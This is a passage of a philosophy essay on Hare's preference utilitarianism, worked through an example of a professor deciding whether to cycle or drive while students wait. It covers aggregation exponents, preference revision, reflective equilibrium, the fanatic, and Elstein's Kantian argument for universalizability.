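Dietrich and List also point out that people can manipulate an average by exaggerating. For (+4, -2, -1) the utilitarian sum is +1, but if John claims that his -2 is a -4, the sum falls to -1 and the professor drives. Nobody can gain by exaggerating under a median rule. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves a related result for people who each propose an interval instead of a single number: a rule that treats them alike can be both efficient and immune to such manipulation only if it is a median rule and the number of people is odd. This would matter if the professor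 had to rely on what the students told the secretary, but Conditional Reflection applies to someone who fully knows what they want, and such a person can't be deceived.

They also observe that averaging estimates of an earthquake's severity means little if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale is arbitrary. The same is true of strengths of preference, whatever the value of k. If the professor recorded the square of each strength, her profile would be (+16, -9, -4), with an average of +1, and she would cycle, as she does with k = 3 on the original scale. So "in proportion to its strength" has a definite meaning only if something fixes the scale before anyone chooses k. Preferences about gambles might do this.

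### Three options

A better reason for k = 2 comes from choices among several options, given a scale with a common unit. In the earlier example with a bus, the professor's, John's and Mary's figures were 6, 1 and 2 for the bike, 4, 4 and 3 for the bus, and 1, 6 and 5 for the car. The city-block measure gives each option its median figure, which is 2 for the bike, 4 for the bus and 5 for the car. The car wins, as it did with averages. But the zero of each person's scale was arbitrary, so the professor can add 10 to all John's figures without changing his preferences between the options. The medians then become 6, 4 and 5, and she takes the bike, although the averages keep their order. With three or more people, every exponent other than 2 has this defect for some set of figures, because adding a constant to one person's figures can then change x by different amounts for different options.

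A defender of another exponent could avoid this by comparing two options at a time. He would subtract each person's figure for one option from her figure for the other, so that the arbitrary zero disappears, and apply the method to the resulting profile. But the comparisons can then go round in a circle:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Bus | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 2 | 3 |

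Between the bike and the bus, the profile is (+1, -2, +1). The two weaker preferences for the bike have a combined pull of 2, and the stronger one for the bus has a pull of 2ᵏ⁻¹. If k is between 1 and 2, the pull for the bus is less than 2, so the bike wins. By the same calculation, the bus beats the car and the car beats the bike. If k is above 2, every result is reversed, and the professor's preferences still form a circle. All three options tie only at k = 2, as their equal totals suggest they should. In general, sums cannot produce a circle, because if one option has a higher total than a second, and the second has a higher total than a third, then the first also has a higher total than the third.

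Someone who had never heard of utilitarianism could want her verdicts to be free of circles and independent of where each person's scale starts. Within the Minkowski family, and with three or more people, those two demands are enough to select k = 2. But they are not morally neutral. An egalitarian may think it matters how well off John would be compared with the professor under each option, not just how much better one option is for him than another. For her the zero on each person's scale is not arbitrary, so she has no reason to want verdicts that are independent of it.

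## What gives preferences and the demand for uniformity their authority

With squared distances, revision always gives the same verdict as simultaneous extrapolation, but the two methods give the professor different reasons for accepting it. Suppose John asks her afterwards how she decided.

If she extrapolated one preference at a time, she went cycling, and she can only tell John that she wanted her ride more than he minded waiting, and more than Mary minded it. Under this method, a single preference decides the outcome if it is stronger than each opposing preference taken separately, so John's -3 could have been -1 or -3.9 without changing the result.

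If she extrapolated all her preferences at once, she drove. She can then tell John that his dislike of waiting was a reason to drive and that, together with Mary's, it outweighed her own reason to cycle. Every preference counts as a reason, even when it is outweighed.

If she revised her preferences, she also drove, but she can't give John's dislike of waiting as a reason, only that -1/3 was the nearest single value to three numbers, one of which matched his. Here the profile as a whole has authority, and the uniformity constraint overrides every preference in it, so none of +4, -3 and -2 survives. Even if all three of them wanted her to drive, as in (-3, -3, -2), she would have to replace every number with -8/3, although nobody disagreed about what she should do. Yet the constraint itself favours neither cycling nor driving, since any (x, x, x) satisfies it.

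### An authoritative preference with content

In formal work on preference revision, the authority usually lies in a new preference that says something definite. The agent in Haret and Wallner's theory receives such a preference from a source she does not question, and has to fit her old ranking to it. In their example, a streaming service believes that a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy. The user then reports liking the comedy better than the arthouse film. Three complete rankings fit the report:

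| New ranking | Pairs that change order | What survives of the old ranking |
|---|---|---|
| comedy, arthouse film, biopic | 2 | arthouse film above biopic |
| biopic, comedy, arthouse film | 2 | biopic above comedy |
| comedy, biopic, arthouse film | 3 | nothing |

The last ranking departs further from the old one than it needs to. The other two are equally close, so the agent can't use distance to choose between them. Haret and Wallner prove that this kind of difficulty is general. No measure of distance that meets four natural conditions will always produce a result that a single preference statement can express. They therefore have the agent rank the comparisons themselves and give up the one she holds less strongly. They credit the economist Amartya Sen with the idea of settling conflicts among preferences with preferences about those preferences.

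The professor could revise her own ranking in this way. In the earlier example, she gave the bike 6, the bus 4 and the car 1. Suppose the department now adopts a rule that professors must prefer the car to the bike when students are waiting, and she accepts it. The closest rankings to her original that satisfy the rule are car-bike-bus and bus-car-bike. She prefers the bus to the car by 3 and the bike to the bus by only 2, so she keeps the stronger preference and takes the bus. The rule excludes the bike, and her own preferences decide between the bus and the car. John's and Mary's preferences have no influence unless whoever wrote the rule took them into account.

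She has to accept the rule however much she loves cycling. In the version of the theory that yields a single ranking, the only exception is an incoherent input, such as a rule that puts the car above the bike, the bike above the bus and the bus above the car. She ignores such an input and keeps her old ranking. The version that relies on distance gives the old ranking no comparable protection, and its axioms even allow an agent to discard all her old preferences whenever they conflict with the new one.

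Haret and Wallner mention John Harsanyi's 1955 distinction between subjective and ethical preferences as one kind of conflict their theory might cover. Subjective preferences are those a person actually has, on whatever grounds, while ethical preferences are those she has when she attends only to impersonal considerations, as if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. The professor's subjective ranking is bike, bus, car. Her ethical ranking, based on the average figures for all three people, is car, bus, bike. If she treats the whole ethical ranking as authoritative, it reverses every comparison in her subjective ranking, so she can preserve none of them.

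She could not have used the ethical ranking as an input without first working it out, and Hare's argument and both repairs address how she does that. Formal revision applies once she has a moral ranking and wants to bring her other preferences into line with it. It gives her no way to tell whether the ranking deserves its authority, so she could start with a bigot's rule and revise her preferences just as easily.

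### Why start from preferences?

T. M. Scanlon asked in 1988 whether preferences are the only considerations on which a rational choice of universal prescriptions can rest. Elstein thinks it is easy to explain why preferences should count at all, since people have them and can't seriously believe that morality should disregard their own. That seems right, but it only gives the professor a reason to count her own preferences. She still needs Conditional Reflection to extend the point to John's and Mary's.

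It is harder to explain why nothing else should count. Suppose the students hardly mind waiting and the profile is (+4, -2, -1), so the sum favours cycling. The professor may still be convinced that people who have agreed to meet someone should not dawdle for the sake of a pleasant ride. A philosopher with Scanlon's doubts could say that her agreement is itself a reason to hurry, whatever anyone prefers.

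Elstein replies that Hare is trying to construct reasons out of preferences, so he can't assume any reasons at the start. Scanlon's later work constructs moral rightness out of reasons but takes the reasons themselves as given, so his objection assumes a view of ethics that Hare rejects. This reply shows that Hare is consistent, but it wouldn't persuade someone who already thinks that agreements give reasons. To persuade them, Elstein relies on his separate case for expressivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and do not primarily describe facts.

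Scanlon may instead have had in mind reflective equilibrium, the method John Rawls made famous. Someone using it goes back and forth between general principles and considered judgements about particular cases, meaning judgements she has corrected for bias and ignorance. She revises whichever seem less secure until they all fit together. The professor's conviction about agreements would then count against any theory that required her to cycle.

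Elstein's main objection is that the result depends on which judgements a person starts with. His example comes from Rawls himself. Harsanyi had argued that the obvious way to set up a choice behind the veil of ignorance leads to utilitarianism, and Elstein says Rawls reached a different principle because he adjusted the set-up to fit his anti-utilitarian judgements. In the professor's case, a similar adjustment changes the verdict from driving to cycling.

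A defender of reflective equilibrium has to say what this dependence means for moral truth. If reaching an equilibrium makes a moral judgement true, then people who start with different judgements may end up with different truths. If the method is instead a way of discovering truths, then considered judgements must be evidence, and Elstein complains that the method's defenders don't treat them that way. He imagines two friends at a bus stop who disagree about the number on a distant bus. Neither should trust her own eyes more than her friend's without a reason to think she sees better, yet in reflective equilibrium each person is supposed to fit her theory to her own judgements.

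The bus example shows that people should give weight to each other's judgements. It doesn't show that the judgements are worthless, so a defender could accept the correction and include everyone's. Elstein answers that nobody has given a reason to treat considered judgements as evidence. Hare did give them a little weight, because he thought they mostly reflect principles people have absorbed, which are likely to be fairly good. But he thought they lose this weight once critical thinking shows that a different principle is better. Rønnow-Rasmussen explains that Hare also thought it circular to settle a moral problem by consulting intuitions, because the problem arises only when someone has questioned those intuitions.

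Preferences also vary from person to person, but this is less of a problem for Hare's method. John, Mary and the professor all have to consider the same three preferences, whereas in reflective equilibrium each might start from different convictions.

Brad Hooker defends reflective equilibrium on the ground that there is no alternative. He argues that nobody can evaluate anything without relying on some evaluative conviction, and he sees no reason to favour an abstract principle over convictions about cases. If he is right, universalizability is just one more conviction, and the professor may weigh it against what she thinks about agreements. Elstein therefore needs to show that universalizability has a different status from such convictions, so his defence of preferences depends on his Kantian argument about agency.

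### The fanatic

A moral conviction might still enter the profile as a preference. Hare already counts it as one, because he takes accepting a prescription to be a form of preferring. The fanatic is the hardest case, because he holds his ideal so strongly that he endorses it even when he imagines being its victim. One of Elstein's examples is a man who wants everyone to listen to Wagner, whether they like it or not.

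If he extrapolates one preference at a time, the music plays as long as his ideal is stronger than any single neighbour's objection. Simultaneous extrapolation and revision also count his ideal, but they let the neighbours' objections add up against it.

Hare distinguished fanatics who have examined their principles from those who haven't. We can tell those who haven't that they hold their principles arbitrarily. Of those who have, some reject the argument for utilitarianism, and we can answer them by defending the argument. A harder fanatic to answer accepts the argument and says that his ideal is compatible with it. If he calls his ideal a moral principle, Elstein will ask how he derives it from universalizability, which Elstein thinks is the only source of moral principles. The fanatic does better to say that he just happens to want Wagner played everywhere, as the professor just happens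 to want to cycle, since nobody asks her to justify that.

Hare changed his mind about how much he could say to the fanatic. Rønnow-Rasmussen notes that *Freedom and Reason* left room in 1963 for moral disagreements that did not come from mistakes of fact or logic, and that in 1981 Hare claimed to have excluded them. But in 1988 he conceded that if Conditional Reflection does not cover ideals, "we cannot argue with him". In that case other people need not take on the fanatic's ideal, but he already has it without reflecting anyone else's. Elstein replies, as he does about a professor with an ideal against driving, that the fanatic can't prescribe that his ideal should count in situations where he occupies someone else's position, so he must not count it in his own.

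Elstein also thinks that the fanatic would seldom win even if his ideal counted, provided that each person's preferences carry the same total weight. Say that total is 100 and the fanatic wants to imprison people for their sexuality. A victim's wish to stay out of prison is among their strongest, so it might weigh 50. If the ideal takes up 60 of the fanatic's 100, the balance is 60 - 50 = +10 with one victim and 60 - 100 = -40 with two. The ideal has to be just about his strongest preference to outweigh even one victim's wish, and it can't outweigh those of several. This reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the fanatic can still win against a single victim.

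There are also reasons to leave out moral convictions that aren't fanatical. Suppose the profile is (+4, -2, -1), and a colleague who isn't waiting thinks the professor ought to drive because John and Mary dislike waiting. If the professor adds this conviction to the profile as -2, the sum changes from +1 to -1. But the colleague has nothing at stake, and her only ground is the students' dislike, which the professor has already counted. The professor would have a similar problem if she counted her opinion that she ought to cycle as an additional preference for cycling, since the opinion would then help confirm itself.

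Leaving convictions out has a drawback, because people often care more about them than about their own comfort. A pacifist who objects to paying for weapons wants others to consider whether he is right, not only how much the payment upsets him. Neither method can do that by giving his conviction a number. This seems reason enough to keep convictions out of the profile, but a defender of reflective equilibrium can still say that they belong elsewhere in the professor's deliberation.

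### Satisfying preferences and endorsing what people prefer

*Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg, 1996) distinguishes two interpretations of preference utilitarianism, which Brannmark (1998) summarises. On the satisfaction interpretation, the satisfaction of people's preferences has value for its own sake, while on the object interpretation, the things they prefer do. If John wants the professor to arrive soon, the value lies in his getting what he wants on the satisfaction interpretation, and in her arriving soon on the object interpretation.

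Rabinowicz and Österberg connect the interpretations with two pictures of a utilitarian, as a spectator and as a participant. The spectator stands back from her own involvement and values satisfaction wherever it occurs, while the participant takes on other people's concerns. Hare's deliberator looks much more like the participant. Conditional Reflection gives the professor a preference against cycling for the case in which she is John, but not a general wish that John's preferences be satisfied. Her final preference is also about cycling, whether she reaches it by extrapolation or by revision.

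The interpretations can lead to different choices when preferences change. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that one can satisfy a preference either by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. Suppose the secretary could hypnotise John and Mary so that they no longer minded waiting. If the professor then cycled, she would satisfy her own preference of 4 and frustrate nobody's. On the satisfaction interpretation, this is better than driving, which satisfies preferences of 3 and 2 and frustrates one of 4, for a balance of +1. On the object interpretation, if the students' original preferences determine what is valuable, cycling still scores -1 after the hypnosis, because they wanted her to come soon and she hasn't.

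Zinke argues that it sometimes seems morally right to satisfy people by changing their preferences. For instance, someone might help a friend stop longing for a career he can't have. Hypnotising two students to get a bicycle ride is much less attractive, but a defender of the satisfaction interpretation can point out that the students would probably object to the hypnosis, and that this preference counts too.

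The object interpretation has its own difficulty. A reviewer for the Brown Electronic Article Review Service notes that its defence makes value depend on what people *actually* prefer, even in imagined circumstances where nobody has those preferences. Suppose the professor asks what she ought to do if John and Mary enjoyed waiting. Their actual dislike of waiting would still count, so she ought to drive, although no one in the imagined case wants her to. The reviewer objects that such a theory can recommend decidedly anti-utilitarian choices and so would not be preference utilitarianism.

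Hare's deliberator avoids this result. Conditional Reflection ties her preference about an imagined case to what she would want *in* that case, so if John enjoyed waiting, she would take on his enjoyment. She can therefore endorse what people prefer without applying their actual preferences to circumstances where they no longer have them. But endorsement is demanding. When she takes on the caretaker's wish to see students grow anxious, she has to favour their anxiety to some extent, whereas a spectator need only think it good in one respect that he gets his way. The participant therefore has more reason to correct or exclude malicious preferences beforehand.

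Rabinowicz (1996), who defends the object interpretation, says in a short Swedish version of the joint paper that he and Österberg clarified their disagreement but did not resolve it.

### Why must the preference be uniform?

Hare thinks the professor needs a uniform preference because of what "ought" means. Elstein objects that even if Hare is right about the word, the professor can ask why she should keep using it. She might adopt another word, "shmought", which works like "ought" except that it allows exceptions for particular people. She could then say that she shmought to cycle, and that nobody else in her position shmought to. Hare can tell her that she has stopped making moral judgements and started what Elstein calls "shmoralising", but he can't tell her what is wrong with that.

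Simon Blackburn raised the problem with Hare after reading a draft of *Moral Thinking*, and Hare answered that people have prudential reasons to think morally. Elstein points out that these are at most reasons not to abandon morality altogether. Someone who shmoralises could keep the rules against lying and theft, with all their advantages, and make an exception only for her bicycle.

Elstein therefore looks for a requirement that doesn't depend on moral words. His argument, which he finds in Kant, goes roughly as follows:

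1. Anyone who justifies a norm by citing a fact relies on a further norm that makes the fact relevant. If the professor ought to drive because students are waiting, then waiting students must be something that matters.
2. The further norm needs justifying in turn. Either this goes on for ever and no norm has any justification, or there is a norm that does not rest on a further reason. Kant called it a categorical imperative.
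3. Such a norm can't apply only to certain people, because the restriction would need a reason, and the norm would then depend on another one. It must therefore be universal.
4. An agent can't do without norms altogether. To be an agent is to deliberate, and to deliberate is to look for what one has reason to do.

So the professor is committed to a universal norm simply because she is an agent. "Shmought" fails at the third step, since she would need a reason why this particular professor is special.

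Kant held that people should act only on maxims they can *will* as universal laws. Critics such as Allen Wood see a gap, because it isn't clear why what anyone wills should affect which norms are valid. Elstein fills the gap with expressivism. If judging a norm to be valid is a kind of willing, then judging it to be universally valid is willing that everyone follow it. This also makes it less surprising that Hare starts from preferences, since on this view moral judgements and preferences are similar kinds of attitude. But the first step of the argument also applies to utilitarians. They need a reason for claiming that the strength of a preference matters, just as someone who gives double weight to the bicycle's owner needs a reason for doing so.

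Hare's answer and Elstein's support different methods. Hare's requirement on the word "ought" applies only to the professor's final judgement, which is all that revision needs. If every judgement about reasons must be universal, as on Elstein's answer, she also has grounds for universalizing each preference that she counts as a reason. This is the step in simultaneous extrapolation that Rabinowicz questioned.

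The stronger requirement makes morality much harder to escape. Hare leaves the professor free to cycle as long as she doesn't claim that she ought to. On Elstein's account, if she merely thinks she has reason to cycle, her judgement must hold for anyone in her position. This exposes Elstein to his own complaint against Vendler, because under his version of the argument, anyone who deliberates and understands what a preference is seems committed to utilitarianism, and that includes nearly everyone.

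Barry Stroud raised a general objection to arguments of this kind in 1968, which is that showing that people *must* believe something does not show that it is true. Skidmore replied in 2002 that norms are different, because a norm that every thinker has to accept is thereby valid. Elstein thinks this is too quick, since "whatever we must accept is valid" is itself a norm, and a sceptic can doubt it. He thinks unavoidability establishes validity only when we look at normative judgements from outside, as attitudes that people have. From that perspective, an attitude that no agent can avoid is as valid as any attitude could be. This may satisfy a philosopher who is explaining the professor's behaviour, but it helps the professor less, because she is deciding what to do and can still wonder whether a norm she can't avoid is a mistake.

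In 2006, David Enoch applied the question about shmoralising to agency. His main target was Christine Korsgaard, who also tries to ground norms in what it is to be an agent. He asked why anyone should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does something similar without the aims that agency involves. Elstein answers that the professor can stop using a word but can't stop being an agent. Enoch had anticipated this answer and argued that a person may be unable to leave a game and still play it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest", without accepting its aims as her own. She needs a *reason* to accept them, and being unable to leave doesn't give her one.

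Elstein admits that he doesn't fully understand the objection. He attributes only one aim to agents, deliberating about what to do, and he can't see how anyone could deliberate without looking for the right answer. If the professor asks why she should care what she has reason to do, she is already asking for a reason.

That is a good reply to someone who protests against deliberation as such. It is less effective against a professor who deliberates willingly and decides that enjoying the ride is reason enough. She is wholehearted about being an agent, but she sees no need for a universal norm behind her enjoyment. Elstein would say that she relies on one whether or not she notices it. To persuade her, he has to defend the claim that every reason rests on a further norm, and that claim doesn't follow from her inability to stop being an agent.
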